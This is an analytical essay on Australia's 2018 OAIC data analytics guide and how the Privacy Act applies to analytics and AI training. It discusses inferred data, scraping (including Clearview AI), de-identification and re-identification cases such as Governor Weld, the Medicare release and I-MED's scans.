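# The OAIC Guide to Data Analytics and the Australian Privacy Principles (2018)

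## Where the Guide came from and what legal force it has

The *Guide to Data Analytics and the Australian Privacy Principles* is a non-binding explanation of how Australia's Privacy Act 1988 applies to data analytics, which includes big data, data mining, linking separate datasets and some uses of machine learning. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator for privacy and freedom of information, published it on 21 March 2018 for government agencies and private companies. The OAIC expected readers to know some privacy law already.

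### The law behind the Guide

The Australian Parliament created the OAIC in 2010, and the Governor-General appoints the Information Commissioner who heads it. The office enforces the Privacy Act, which contains 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). The APPs are legally binding, but they are closer to broad standards than to detailed rules. For example, an organisation must take "reasonable steps" to secure the information it holds and may collect only what is "reasonably necessary" for its functions. What counts as reasonable depends on the case, so much is left for guidance to explain.

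Most federal agencies must follow the APPs, as must companies and non-profit bodies with an annual turnover above A$3 million. Turnover includes all income but not assets or capital gains, according to the OAIC's *Small business* page. Most small businesses therefore fall outside the Act, but it covers some whatever their turnover, including private health service providers, contractors to the federal government and credit reporting bodies. The most important exception for analytics is trade in data. Under section 6D of the *Privacy Act 1988*, as published by AustLII, a business loses the exemption if it discloses personal information about someone for "a benefit, service or advantage", or provides one in order to collect such information. A three-person firm that buys and sells customer profiles can therefore be bound by the APPs, as a bank is.

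The exempt group has also shrunk since 2018. Anti-money-laundering law began to cover lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and similar trades on 1 July 2026. Dynamic Business' *New anti-money laundering laws could get your business fined over privacy, too* reported that firms below the A$3 million threshold can now face fines under the Privacy Act as well.

The Act applies to personal information, which section 6(1) defines as "information or an opinion about an identified individual", or about one who is "reasonably identifiable", whether or not it is true or recorded in material form. The inclusion of untrue information matters for data analytics because much of what an analyst produces is a guess. The OAIC gives the example of an organisation that infers a person's tastes from web browsing and past purchases. The inference is personal information even when it is wrong. A company therefore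 cannot exclude a customer profile from the Act by arguing that it is only a probability or is mistaken.

Context can also make data personal information. In another of the Guide's examples, an agency wants to use records from fire and rescue services to model the causes of fires. Many fires happen in people's homes, and an address can point to a person, so as a precaution the agency handles the records as personal information.

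Sensitive information is a narrower class with stricter rules, and includes information about health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and criminal record. An organisation generally needs the person's consent to collect it. An analyst can also infer it from records that are not themselves sensitive.

### The draft of 2016 and the text of 2018

The Guide began as a document on big data. In May 2016 Timothy Pilgrim, then Privacy Commissioner and acting Information Commissioner, released a consultation draft titled *Guide to big data and the Australian Privacy Principles* and took comments until 26 July. The OAIC's survival had been in doubt until shortly before then. Computerworld's *Privacy watchdog works on big data guidelines* noted that the government had used that year's budget to back away from a decision to replace the office.

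Journalists and law firms quoted parts of the draft that survived in the final Guide. The phrase "fundamental shift in analytical processes", which HWL Ebsworth's *Big data 'honey pots’ and cyber hacking risk* took from the draft, remains in the final text. So does the research firm Gartner's definition of big data by volume, velocity and variety. A sentence Computerworld quoted, on what to weigh when assessing the risk of re-identification, changed little except that "organisations" replaced "entities". In remarks for the launch, Pilgrim said that big data tested principles such as notice, consent and use limitation, but that the APPs were "technologically neutral" and so left organisations room to adapt. Part Two of the final Guide opens with the same argument in nearly the same words.

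The clearest change from the draft is in scope. According to Bright Law's *Big data and the Australian Privacy Principles*, the draft's term "big data activities" covered big data analytics and the handling of personal information before and after it. The final version covers data integration, data mining and data matching as well as big data, so it also concerns companies with modest customer databases.

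Winston & Strawn's *Australia issues draft big data guidance* found "not many specific or concrete directions" in the draft. That criticism still partly applies to the final text, where much of the advice amounts to thinking about a risk early, though short examples such as the one about fire records help.

The OAIC issued the final version alongside a new guide to de-identification, according to Holding Redlich's *Data sharing and analytics* (2018). Pilgrim retired two days later, on 23 March 2018, and Angelene Falk became acting commissioner on 24 March, according to the OAIC's *Annual Report 2017–18*. The Governor-General appointed Falk to the permanent posts on 16 August.

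Falk had held senior positions at the OAIC since 2012 and had been Deputy Commissioner since 2016, so she was probably involved in the Guide to some extent, but the annual report doesn't document any involvement. The report lists the Guide among the year's outputs without naming an author, and describes the Regulation and Strategy Branch as the part of the office that provides guidance. In her foreword, Falk credits the year's achievements to Pilgrim's "dedication and vision". The safest description is that the OAIC wrote the Guide under Pilgrim and Falk inherited it.

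### What force a non-binding guide has

The OAIC states in section 1.1 that the Guide "is not legally binding", but that it will refer to the Guide when carrying out its functions under the Act. An organisation that departs from the Guide therefore breaks the law only if it also breaches the Act or a code under the Act. But the Guide tells organisations in advance how the regulator is likely to read the relevant principle if somebody complains about an analytics project.

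The commissioner can act on that reading by investigating a complaint or opening an investigation unprompted, formally determining that an organisation interfered with someone's privacy, and asking the Federal Court for a civil penalty when the interference is serious or repeated. The office seldom made formal rulings at the time. The OAIC reported that in 2017–18 it received 2,947 privacy complaints and made three determinations, two of which dismissed the complaint. When Pilgrim left, InnovationAus' *Privacy office at breaking point* reported the view of a former privacy commissioner of the state of Victoria that the office's resources were "stretched beyond breaking point". The Guide probably had most of its influence through lawyers and privacy officers who followed it without waiting for enforcement.

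The OAIC can also register APP codes, which have more legal force than the Guide because they bind the organisations they cover. Since 1 July 2018, one such code has required federal agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment (a structured study of a project's effects on privacy) for every project with a high privacy risk, whereas the Guide only recommends one. The OAIC tells readers to use the Guide together with its general APP Guidelines, which explain what each principle requires and how the OAIC interprets it.

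The Guide does not separate law from advice as clearly as it should. Its executive summary lists twelve recommendations under a heading about "best practice". One is to comply with APP 7, the principle on direct marketing, which is a legal duty. Another is to consider letting people choose among the uses that a privacy notice describes, which is mostly a courtesy. A reader who wants to know what the law requires has to check the principles themselves.

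### What the Guide covers

Part One introduces the concepts, including de-identification and privacy impact assessments. Part Two goes through nine of the 13 APPs.

| APP | Subject | Discussed in Part Two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open and transparent management, including a privacy policy | Yes |
| 2 | Anonymity and pseudonymity | No |
| 3 | Collection of solicited personal information | Yes |
| 4 | Unsolicited personal information | Yes |
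| 5 | Notice to people about collection | Yes |
| 6 | Use and disclosure | Yes |
| 7 | Direct marketing | Yes |
| 8 | Disclosure to recipients overseas | Yes |
| 9 | Government identifiers | No |
| 10 | Quality of personal information | Yes |
| 11 | Security | Yes |
| 12 | Access by the person concerned | No |
| 13 | Correction | No |

The Guide has no chapter on the last two principles, access and correction. This is a weakness, because people rely on them to find out about a wrong inference and get an organisation to change it. The OAIC does remind organisations that they must consider every principle.

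The OAIC pairs "risk points" with "privacy tips" throughout both parts and collects them in an attachment. One risk point is that analytics may lead to re-identification if an organisation has de-identified its data poorly. The matching tip is to assess that risk and choose techniques accordingly.

Section 1.4 lists five tendencies that, in the OAIC's view, separate current analytics from older methods:

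- Analysts apply algorithms to discover relationships in data, where they once tested a particular hypothesis.
- The processing is complex and lacks human input, so the reasons for a decision can be hard to understand.
- Organisations collect "all the data" they can get instead of a sample.
- They use data for secondary purposes, meaning purposes other than the one for which they collected it, and often take data from third parties.
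- They collect in new ways. Connected devices and mobile apps gather information passively, and analysis itself creates more.

These habits conflict with the principles. Collecting "all the data" is hard to reconcile with APP 3, which for private organisations limits collection to what is reasonably necessary. APP 5 requires organisations to tell people what their information is for, which an analyst looking for unforeseen relationships cannot easily do.

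The OAIC names artificial intelligence and machine learning in the first of the five, in half a sentence, as techniques that analytics can involve. Elsewhere it mostly refers to "algorithms". This vocabulary suits an insurer looking for correlations in its own records better than a company training a model on text or images from millions of strangers.

### The claim that the principles can adapt to AI

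Seven months after the Guide was published, Falk reused some of its material in the OAIC's *Submission on Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), a letter of 19 October to Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner. Falk argued that the APPs are technology neutral and so remain relevant as technology changes, including with AI. Falk also listed seven effects that AI may have on privacy. Four come almost word for word from the Guide's summary of the risks of data analytics: combining many sources, generating new personal information, finding unforeseen purposes for data and keeping it longer in case it proves useful. Falk added inferences from data that may be inaccurate, bias, and the limited transparency of algorithmic decisions.

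Falk concluded that the APPs provide a foundation to address "many of these challenges", particularly through transparency, data quality and the right of access (one of the principles without a chapter in the Guide). The OAIC was also watching the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions, to see whether Australia could adopt any of it.

In 2019 the OAIC repeated the claim in a submission to Standards Australia, the national standards body, which was considering standards for AI. It wrote that principles-based law is flexible and "can adapt to changing and emerging technologies". Much of the submission concerns areas where adapting is hard. AI tools may produce results that their programmers did not expect, so the purpose of collecting the information may change. People may struggle to give informed and specific consent to processing that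 is difficult to explain. An organisation that trains an AI tool on personal information may breach APP 6 unless it collected the information for that purpose or an exception applies. The OAIC hoped that technical standards would add some of the missing detail, such as a baseline for what an organisation should be able to tell a person about an automated decision.

The claim holds in one sense, because the Act defines personal information without reference to any technology and so covers new techniques that handle it without needing an amendment. That doesn't guarantee that its rules are clear or protective enough, and governments since have thought that the law needed more. Parliament added transparency duties for automated decisions in 2024. On 31 August 2026 the government released a draft bill through the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* consultation, which closed on 18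 September with the bill still subject to further consideration. Adam Ford, in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, writes that perhaps its most significant proposal is a fairness test. Organisations would have to show that their collection, use and disclosure of personal information are objectively fair and reasonable, and could no longer rely on consent and a long privacy notice alone.

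On 21 October 2024 the OAIC published two guides specifically about AI, one on training generative models (systems that produce text, images or other content) and one on using commercial AI products. Falk's term had ended that August (OAIC, *Appointment of next Australian Information Commissioner*, 2024). The 2018 Guide is still on the OAIC's website under its original date, with no notice at the top that the OAIC has withdrawn or replaced it.

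## Collecting personal information and reusing it for new purposes

APP 3 and APP 6 limit data analytics the most. APP 3 governs what personal information an organisation may collect, and APP 6 governs what it may do with that information.

### What an organisation may collect

In section 2.2 of the Guide, the OAIC explains four requirements of APP 3:

- The information must be reasonably necessary for the organisation's functions or activities.
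- The organisation must collect it by lawful and fair means.
- It must get the information from the person concerned, unless that is unreasonable or impracticable.
- If the information is sensitive, it needs the person's consent, unless an exception applies.

The first requirement is slightly less strict for government agencies, which may also collect information that is "directly related" to their functions. The Guide gives both alternatives without specifying that the second applies only to agencies, so a company could think the law permits more than it does.

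Collecting "all the data" conflicts with the first requirement because an organisation has to be able to justify a collection when it makes it, but an exploratory analyst learns what a dataset is good for only by analysing it. The OAIC says organisations should work out early why they need each dataset and what they expect to learn from it, and should use a privacy impact assessment (PIA) to do so. It warns only that using "all the data" for "unknown purposes" will expose an organisation "to privacy compliance risks". The principle supports the stronger conclusion that a company shouldn't collect a dataset if it can't name the function the dataset serves, because it can't show that the dataset is necessary. The OAIC came close to this in its 2024 guide on training generative AI models, which tells developers to specify a current purpose and not to collect information for "a potential, undefined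 future AI product".

The Guide gives the example of a company that analyses its customer database to target its marketing and finds that divorced customers are more likely to have children than customers who never married. The OAIC comments that this finding may be interesting but not relevant to the company's functions. The example is weaker than it looks because a statistical pattern across a whole customer base isn't information about an identifiable person. APP 3 becomes relevant when the company uses the pattern to label a particular customer as a probable parent.

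A fair means of collection involves no intimidation or deception and isn't unreasonably intrusive. Covert collection is usually unfair, which matters for phone apps and connected devices that record people without their noticing.

Much of the data used in analytics comes from other companies rather than from the people it describes. The OAIC gives the example of a retailer that wants such data to identify advertising trends. The retailer reads the supplier's privacy policy and notices, finds that they clearly mention sharing information with third parties for advertising, and concludes that people would reasonably expect the collection. Its legal position then depends on documents that another company wrote and that many of those people never read.

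The health research exception is probably the most useful to analysts of the exceptions to consent for sensitive information. A private organisation may collect health information without consent if the information is necessary for research relevant to public health or safety, de-identified data would not be enough, and getting consent is impracticable. Under the guidelines that usually apply, a human research ethics committee must also find that the public interest in the research substantially outweighs the public interest in privacy. APP 6 has a similar exception for using health information that an organisation already holds. For that exception, the OAIC warns that some extra expense or work does not in itself make getting consent impracticable.

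### When an inference counts as collection

Under the OAIC's reading of APP 3, an organisation can collect personal information without receiving anything from anyone. "Collects" covers obtaining personal information from any source and by any means, including creating it from information the organisation already holds, which the OAIC calls collection "via creation". For example, combining data that identify nobody may make somebody identifiable, or analysing a known customer's records may produce a new kind of information about that customer.

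The Guide takes three classes of such information from the Information Accountability Foundation, a research body on data policy:

| Class | How the organisation gets it | The OAIC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Automatic recording | Data from online cookies or mobile apps |
| Derived | A simple calculation from an existing dataset | A customer's preferences, from the number of items bought |
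| Inferred | More complex analysis that finds correlations between datasets and uses them to profile people | A prediction of someone's future health |

A cookie that logs a page visit records something new rather than generating it from information already on file, so observed data like this is collected in the ordinary sense. The OAIC's reading makes a difference for inferred data. The OAIC notes in a footnote that such data tends to be less accurate.

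An organisation that creates personal information must consider whether APP 3 would have allowed it to collect the same information. If not, it has to de-identify or destroy the result. The Guide is inconsistent about how firm this duty is. In section 2.2 the OAIC writes that the information "will need to be de-identified or destroyed", but in the executive summary and in the attachment, which reprints the same privacy tip, it writes "may need to be". A privacy officer who relied on the summary could mistake the duty for a suggestion. "Will" is the reading that fits APP 3, and the OAIC returned to it in its 2024 guide on using commercial AI products.

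The OAIC bases the duty on an analogy with APP 4, which covers information an organisation receives without asking for it. The analogy is awkward because a company chooses to run the model that produces an inference. If creating information counts as collecting it, a company that deliberately creates an inference it had no right to collect has arguably already breached APP 3, and deleting the inference doesn't undo the breach. The OAIC's rule works better for inferences made by accident, and its passage on sensitive information refers to organisations that generate such information "inadvertently".

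Collection via creation is the OAIC's interpretation of the Act. In September 2023 the government agreed in principle to amend the definition of collection to expressly cover "inferred or generated" information, according to the consultancy Hawker Britton's *Privacy Act Review Report Government's Response* (2023). It is unclear whether Parliament has since enacted the change. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons' *Privacy Bytes* says the proposals on inferred information make clear that the Act already protects it. If that is right, the amendment would add little to a company's duties, but it would make the OAIC's interpretation much harder to dispute.

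### Using information for a second purpose

Under APP 6, an organisation may use or disclose personal information for the purpose for which it was collected, called the primary purpose. Any other purpose is secondary and requires the person's consent or another exception. The Guide tells organisations to consider whether a new use is "compatible" with the original purpose. That word is looser than the wording of APP 6 and could mislead a reader who reads no further.

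The OAIC's 2024 guide for developers lists four elements of valid consent. The person must be adequately informed, agree voluntarily, and have the capacity to understand and communicate the decision, and the consent must be current and specific. Broad agreement to a privacy policy therefore isn't consent to training an AI model.

Analysts who lack consent will usually rely on the reasonable expectation exception, which has two requirements. First, the person would have to reasonably expect the secondary use. This is an objective test based on what a reasonable and properly informed person would expect, and the organisation has to justify its answer. Second, the secondary purpose must have more than a tenuous link to the primary purpose. If the information is sensitive, the two purposes must be directly related, which means closely associated.

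A new use of personal information must be related to the purpose for which it was collected, as well as reasonably expected. If a company collected information to deliver a parcel, training a model on it doesn't become related to that delivery just because many people may now assume that companies will feed anything they hold into an AI system.

Whether a use counts as secondary depends on how broadly an organisation may describe its primary purpose. If a shop can say that it collects information "to improve the customer experience", very few uses are secondary. The Guide's chapter on APP 6 has no rule about how broad the description may be. In 2024 the OAIC wrote that organisations should interpret an ambiguous purpose narrowly. It gave the example of a social media company, whose primary purpose is to provide the social media service, even if the company had other uses in mind when it collected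 the information.

### Notices that few people read

APP 5 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to notify people that it is collecting their personal information, either before or at the time of collection or as soon as practicable afterwards. Creating personal information counts as collecting it, so the duty also covers information the organisation infers about people. Read literally, this may require a shop to notify its customers of each new kind of score it calculates about them.

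The OAIC concedes that many people do not read privacy notices. It recommends better ones, such as short notices backed by longer versions, videos, messages that appear as a person enters data, and dashboards where people can change their choices. It also gives notices considerable legal weight. In the chapter on APP 6, it suggests that organisations update their privacy policies and notices to cover likely secondary uses, because this may help establish that people would expect those uses or, in some cases, have consented to them. Footnote 28 undercuts much of the point about consent, because it states that an organisation cannot infer consent just from giving notice and generally should not infer it from a failure to object.

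These statements are consistent only because the expectation test is objective. An unread notice proves little about consent, which depends on what the actual person agreed to, but it can still count towards expectation, which is judged from the view of a properly informed person. An organisation can therefore improve its legal position by publishing text that it knows most customers will not see. The main protection against this is the requirement that the new purpose be related to the primary purpose, which is another reason to read primary purposes narrowly.

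An earlier chapter of the Guide illustrates the problem with a Facebook experiment published in 2014. Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to make them happier or sadder. It relied on terms and conditions that mentioned research, but these had not led users to expect such an experiment. Users called it "creepy" and "terrifying", and the company's chief technology officer conceded that Facebook had mishandled the study.

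### Scraped data and old data after 2024

The Guide's chapter on collection does not mention web scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. In its 2024 guide for developers, the OAIC treats scraping as generally covert because developers usually have no good way to notify the people whose information they scrape. Whether scraping is also unfair depends on circumstances that include what people would expect, how sensitive the information is, what the model is for, the risk of harm, whether the person chose to make the information public, and what the developer does to limit the effects on privacy.

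Consent may be the larger obstacle. A recognisable profile picture can count as sensitive information if someone could infer the person's race or a medical condition from it, and a website's failure to block scrapers isn't consent. A developer that scrapes millions of faces can't realistically ask each person for consent, so it would have to delete the pictures unless an exception applied.

The regulator's main ruling on scraping concerned Clearview AI, an American company that had gathered more than three billion images for a facial recognition tool. In October 2021 Falk determined that the company had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and had not taken reasonable steps to notify people, according to the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021). That announcement does not mention the Guide. Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject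 to Australian privacy law?* notes that the breaches included converting the images into machine-readable vectors. This conversion closely resembles collection via creation.

Clearview asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review the ruling. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers' *Case study*, the tribunal found in May 2023 that Clearview had breached the consent rule and, as a result, APP 1, but had committed no other breaches. *The decision is clear* (Kneller, Lynch and Pace, 2023) explains that the tribunal held that the images became sensitive information once Clearview used them for biometric identification. The tribunal did not consider the scraping unfair, according to Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* (2023). Clearview withdrew in August 2023 before the tribunal could make orders, so Falk's determination still stands, according to the OAIC's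 *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024). The finding of unfairness therefore survives even though the tribunal disagreed with it, which may be why the OAIC's later guidance is so careful about unfairness. An internal OAIC email of June 2024 put the cost of a contested hearing at A$550,000, and two months later the office decided to take no further action for the time being.

The 2024 guidance also changed the advice on information that a company already holds. The Guide encourages organisations to update their notices as they find new uses for information. The OAIC later wrote that what people expected when their information was collected deserves particular weight, and that updating a notice or policy afterwards will generally not be enough by itself to change those expectations.

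The OAIC gave two examples. In the first, a social media company that has collected posts since 2010 decides in 2024 to train a language model on them and license the model to others. It updates its privacy policy and proceeds. The OAIC would not permit this if the link to the original purpose is too weak and users would not have expected it. In the second, a chatbot developer states above the text box that it uses people's conversations to retrain the model. It gives more detail in its privacy policy and uses the prompts to improve the same chatbot. The OAIC thinks users would likely expect this.

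The two cases differ in both purpose and timing, so it is hard to know how much each matters. A chatbot developer that gave the same clear notice but licensed the retrained model to other companies would do well on the expectation test but probably fail the relatedness test. A social network that used old posts to improve its own search function would probably pass the relatedness test but do poorly on expectation, and the outcome is less certain.

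The advice on opt-outs is also unclear. When a developer cannot clearly establish both limbs, the OAIC tells it in some passages to seek consent "and/or" offer an opt-out, and in others to seek consent "and" offer one. The difference matters because APP 6 has no exception for people who failed to opt out. At most, the developer can argue from their silence that they expected the use or gave implied consent. The OAIC sets a sensible standard in its guide on commercial AI products, when discussing AI note-taking in meetings. An opt-out is appropriate only if the information is so clear and prominent that people have probably read it, and if failing to opt out has no serious consequences. An emailed policy update would rarely meet this standard.

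### One loyalty card, four uses

Some store chains record what their loyalty card members buy and use the records to choose offers for them. The OAIC says in the Guide that people who join such a scheme for the discounts would likely expect the company to study their spending and market to them. Strictly speaking, direct marketing by companies falls under APP 7, which has a similar expectation test and requires a simple way to opt out.

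The chain then builds a model to predict which members are pregnant. The American retailer Target did this from purchases alone, and coupons it sent to a young woman's home revealed her pregnancy to her family. The OAIC tells the story in its chapter on direct marketing and describes the pregnancy as health information, but it doesn't apply APP 3 to the prediction. Under the OAIC's own tests, the chain fairly clearly needs consent to create a pregnancy score on a member's record, because the score concerns health even if the guess is wrong. Signing up for discounts isn't consent to that. Without consent, the chain would have to de-identify or destroy the scores. APP 7 separately forbids using sensitive information for direct marketing without consent.

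A member's inclusion in a "baby products" segment may be sensitive information even if the chain never records a pregnancy. The OAIC's 2024 guide for developers treats information as potentially sensitive where it "clearly implies" something about a person's health, and inclusion in a segment designed to find pregnant women probably does. A list of everyone who has bought nappies is a harder case because it also includes grandparents.

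Next, the chain joins the purchase records to location data from members' phones. The OAIC writes that tracking customers' movements through their phone data "may not be within reasonable expectations", which is cautious wording for a use that would surprise most members. The Guide doesn't discuss APP 3 here, which would also require the chain to show that it needs to know where members go to run its stores, and that it isn't collecting the data covertly. If it gets the data from a broker, it would have to explain why it couldn't reasonably have asked the members. Repeated visits to a fertility clinic or a mosque could also reveal sensitive information. A clear request in the store's own app, which members could refuse, would solve most of these problems, but the chain would still have to show that it needs the data.

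Finally, the chain trains a model on the combined records and licenses it to other retailers. The Guide has no example like this, but the OAIC discussed a similar case in 2024. It wrote that relatedness will be "difficult to establish" when a company collects information to provide a service and then uses it to train a generative model for sale outside that service, and that many of the same issues arise with other kinds of AI. On that reasoning, the chain would probably fail the second limb even if its members had come to expect such uses. Records older than its first notice about AI would probably fail the first limb too. The chain would need consent, and it would have to leave out the pregnancy scores, which it had no right to create. Alternatively, it could de-identify the records before training.

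## De-identifying data and the risk of re-identification

De-identifying the records would help the store chain because the Privacy Act generally doesn't apply to successfully de-identified data. The chain could then train a model on the records and license it without getting consent or showing that the new purpose is related to the old one.

The OAIC puts de-identification first among the Guide's recommendations and suggests it again where other principles restrict what an analyst can do. All of this advice depends on de-identification working. A company that finds a new purpose for its data can either tell people about that purpose or de-identify the data. If it no longer needs its records, it can de-identify them and keep them for future uses. Before using an overseas cloud service, it should consider whether de-identified data would be enough.

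### What counts as de-identified

To de-identify data, an organisation first removes direct identifiers, such as names and addresses. It must then remove or alter other details that might reveal someone, control the setting in which people use the data, or both. Revealing details include a rare characteristic or an unusual combination of characteristics. To control the setting, the organisation can, for example, limit who may see the data and forbid them by contract to re-identify anyone.

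The OAIC says the risk of re-identification must be "very low", meaning there is no reasonable likelihood that it will happen. The risk depends on who will have the data and what else they know or can find out. The OAIC accepts that it will rarely, if ever, be zero. Later in the same section, the OAIC writes only that the risk "should be low", but the stricter wording defines the test.

The OAIC's *De-identification and the Privacy Act* (2018), a companion guide published the same day, explains in more detail how to apply the test. At a minimum, an organisation must consider whether a motivated and reasonably competent person with no specialist skills could identify someone using the internet and public documents. If it plans to release the data publicly, it must also consider whether experts or people with specific knowledge could identify someone, because anyone can download the data.

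For harder cases, the OAIC refers readers to the De-Identification Decision-Making Framework. The OAIC and Data61, the data innovation group of Australia's national science agency, adapted it from a British framework. Users assess the data together with the environment that will hold it, meaning the other data available there, the people, the infrastructure and the governance.

The Guide gives the example of a company that de-identifies a dataset for its in-house researchers to use in a big data project but keeps the original. If technical or other controls stop the researchers from reaching the original, they may be using de-identified data, while colleagues who handle the original are still handling personal information. This lets the researchers work with more detailed data than the company could safely publish, but the data's legal status depends on controls that outsiders can't see.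 If the researchers' copy leaks onto the web, it could become personal information again.

### The governor of Massachusetts

The Guide illustrates re-identification with an American case. A Massachusetts agency released health insurance data about state employees without their names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. It gave each voter's name, address, postcode, sex and date of birth. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's postcode. An insurance record with the same birth date, sex and postcode could therefore be identified as Weld's, revealing his diagnoses and prescriptions. Sweeney's *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* describes the general method as linking the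 remaining data to other databases or looking for unique characteristics in the remaining data.

The OAIC mistakenly calls Cambridge, rather than Boston, the capital of Massachusetts. It also misdates the Weld case to 2000; *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) dates it to 1997. The OAIC may have confused the case with Sweeney's separate estimate, from 2000, that postcode, birth date and sex could identify 87% of Americans (Barth-Jones, 2016, *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*).

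Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argues that the voter roll didn't prove the match. It listed 54,805 people, about 55% of the city's population, so another man with the same birth date could have lived in the postcode without being on it. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in the postcode. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's is (364/365)^173, or about 62%. With 150 men, the lowest number Barth-Jones thinks likely, the chance is about 66%.

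These figures are probably too low. They treat all the other men as possible doubles, but the voter roll had already ruled out the registered ones. By Barth-Jones's own estimate, about 35% of the city's adults weren't on the roll. If the same was true of these men, only about 60 were left, and the chance that none of them shared the birthday was about 85%.

Barth-Jones's stronger point is that nobody needed the voter roll to find Weld's record. Weld had collapsed in public on 18 May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis and the discharge the next day. Those facts were enough to identify the record. The Guide doesn't mention them, although they are more useful to an organisation assessing its own data because they show that an intruder might also have information from press reports.

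Barth-Jones wrote to defend the American health privacy rules that took effect in 2003. One standard in those rules limits birth dates in released data to the year, and postcodes to the first three digits at most. In a 2011 government test on about 15,000 patient records de-identified to that standard, a team using commercial data correctly matched two. De-identification can therefore work well when the data contains little detail.

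### The Medicare and pharmaceutical records

Australia had its own, larger case, which the Guide doesn't mention. On 1 August 2016 the Department of Health published online the claims and subsidised prescription records of a 10% sample of people in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to the OAIC's *MBS/PBS data publication* (2018), the medical claims ran from 1984 to 2014 and the prescriptions from 2003 to 2014. People downloaded the data about 1,500 times before the department took it down on 8 September.

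The department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and providers, reduced dates of birth to the year, merged the states and territories into four regions, removed very rare items and shifted dates by up to 14 days. It shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so the intervals between treatments stayed exact. Exact intervals are useful for medical research, but they also help anyone trying to recognise a patient.

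In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), the University of Melbourne computer scientists Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague describe two ways they broke these protections. They first reversed the encryption of the provider numbers, after guessing the algorithm from the department's published description. Replacing each provider number with a randomly chosen one would have been safe.

They then looked for patients without decrypting anything, by searching for records that matched facts from Wikipedia and news stories, such as when someone was born, had children or had an operation. Teague started with herself. The data included 17,310 women born in the same year, of whom 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had. Of those, 23 were in her home state, and none matched the exact dates. She wasn't in the sample, but if she had been, her year of birth and her children's birthdays would have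 been enough to find her.

The team ran 43 searches and found seven unique matches, of which they think three or four were right. They can't be sure because a matching record may belong to someone else with a similar history, and the person they were looking for may be among the 90% of people outside the sample. They were fairly confident that they had found one senator through a tuberculosis test, until national statistics showed four such tests in the same months and age range, and the match turned out to be false.

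Culnane and colleagues also counted how many people could be found this way. More than 55,000 women were unique in the sample by their year of birth and the dates on which they had children. Shifting dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 of them unique, and would have seriously harmed many studies of pregnancy. Insurers know far more about patients than newspapers do, and nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014 had a yearly total of Medicare benefits that no one else in the sample had. The same problem arises outside health data. The researchers cite a study of credit card records in which four transactions were enough to single out 90% of people.

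The OAIC published its findings on 23 March 2018, two days after the Guide. It found that the department had breached APP 6 by disclosing personal information about providers, and APPs 1 and 11 through poor governance and inadequate protection. The department couldn't produce a documented decision to release the data. It had also relied on an earlier review of a much more restricted release, which fewer than 20 approved clients used in 2016. The investigation ended when the OAIC accepted an enforceable undertaking from the department.

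The OAIC found no breach of APP 6 in relation to patients. It considered re-identification so laborious, and the risk "for any given patient so low", that patients weren't reasonably identifiable. But it conceded in a footnote that the researchers had probably re-identified a few patients.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which depends on whether an individual is reasonably identifiable. A low average risk across millions of people doesn't protect a woman who gave birth unusually late in life from an acquaintance who knows her age and her child's. It also fits poorly with the companion guide, which requires organisations to consider whether experts could re-identify people in data released publicly. Culnane and colleagues think an undergraduate computing degree would be enough to do so. The better view is that most patients weren't reasonably identifiable but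 some were.

The researchers doubt that anyone can securely de-identify rich individual records without substantially degrading them. A few ordinary facts are often enough to identify someone, so removing unusual people from the data doesn't solve the problem. They also opposed a government plan to make re-identifying published government data a crime, because it would discourage people from looking for flaws and wouldn't stop an insurer from matching records in private.

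The OAIC, by contrast, regards de-identification as a way of managing risk, but it and the researchers give similar practical advice. The OAIC was unsure whether anyone could make such a detailed dataset safe for full public release and still useful, and it suggested limiting such data to trusted recipients. The researchers also suggest controlled access, and publishing totals instead of individual records. The two sides still disagree about the legal effect of de-identification. In the OAIC's view, sufficiently good controls take data outside the Act. Culnane and colleagues warn of a "serious loophole" if people mistake compliance with de-identification guidelines for proper mathematical protection.

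### Medical scans used to train AI

The OAIC later applied its de-identification approach to AI training in an inquiry into I-MED, Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies (complete imaging sessions) and a similar number of diagnostic reports. Annalise.ai, then a joint venture between I-MED and Harrison.ai, used the data to develop and train diagnostic AI. I-MED didn't notify the patients or get their consent. It argued that it didn't need to because it had de-identified the data.

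The OAIC began preliminary inquiries in September 2024, after media reports, and published its report on 31 July 2025. It found that I-MED had taken six technical steps:

- It separated the patient data from the underlying dataset.
- It scanned the records with text recognition software.
- It used two hashing techniques, which replace details with codes, on patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers.
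- It moved dates to a random date within a set number of years.
- It merged some fields into large groups to hide outliers.
- It redacted any text within a scan or within 10% of its edge.

The contract prohibited Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. Annalise.ai also had to store the data securely and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. It reported a "very small number" of such mistakes. The OAIC gives no figure, but says the material was later deleted or de-identified "in both cases", which may mean there were two.

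Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, closed the inquiries because I-MED had reduced the risk of re-identification far enough, though not to zero, and had sound data governance. Kind considered the mistakes relatively minor and thought the companies had handled them appropriately. OAIC staff had found no identifiable personal information in samples that the companies supplied. I-MED's methods also reflected many practices that the American standards body NIST endorses.

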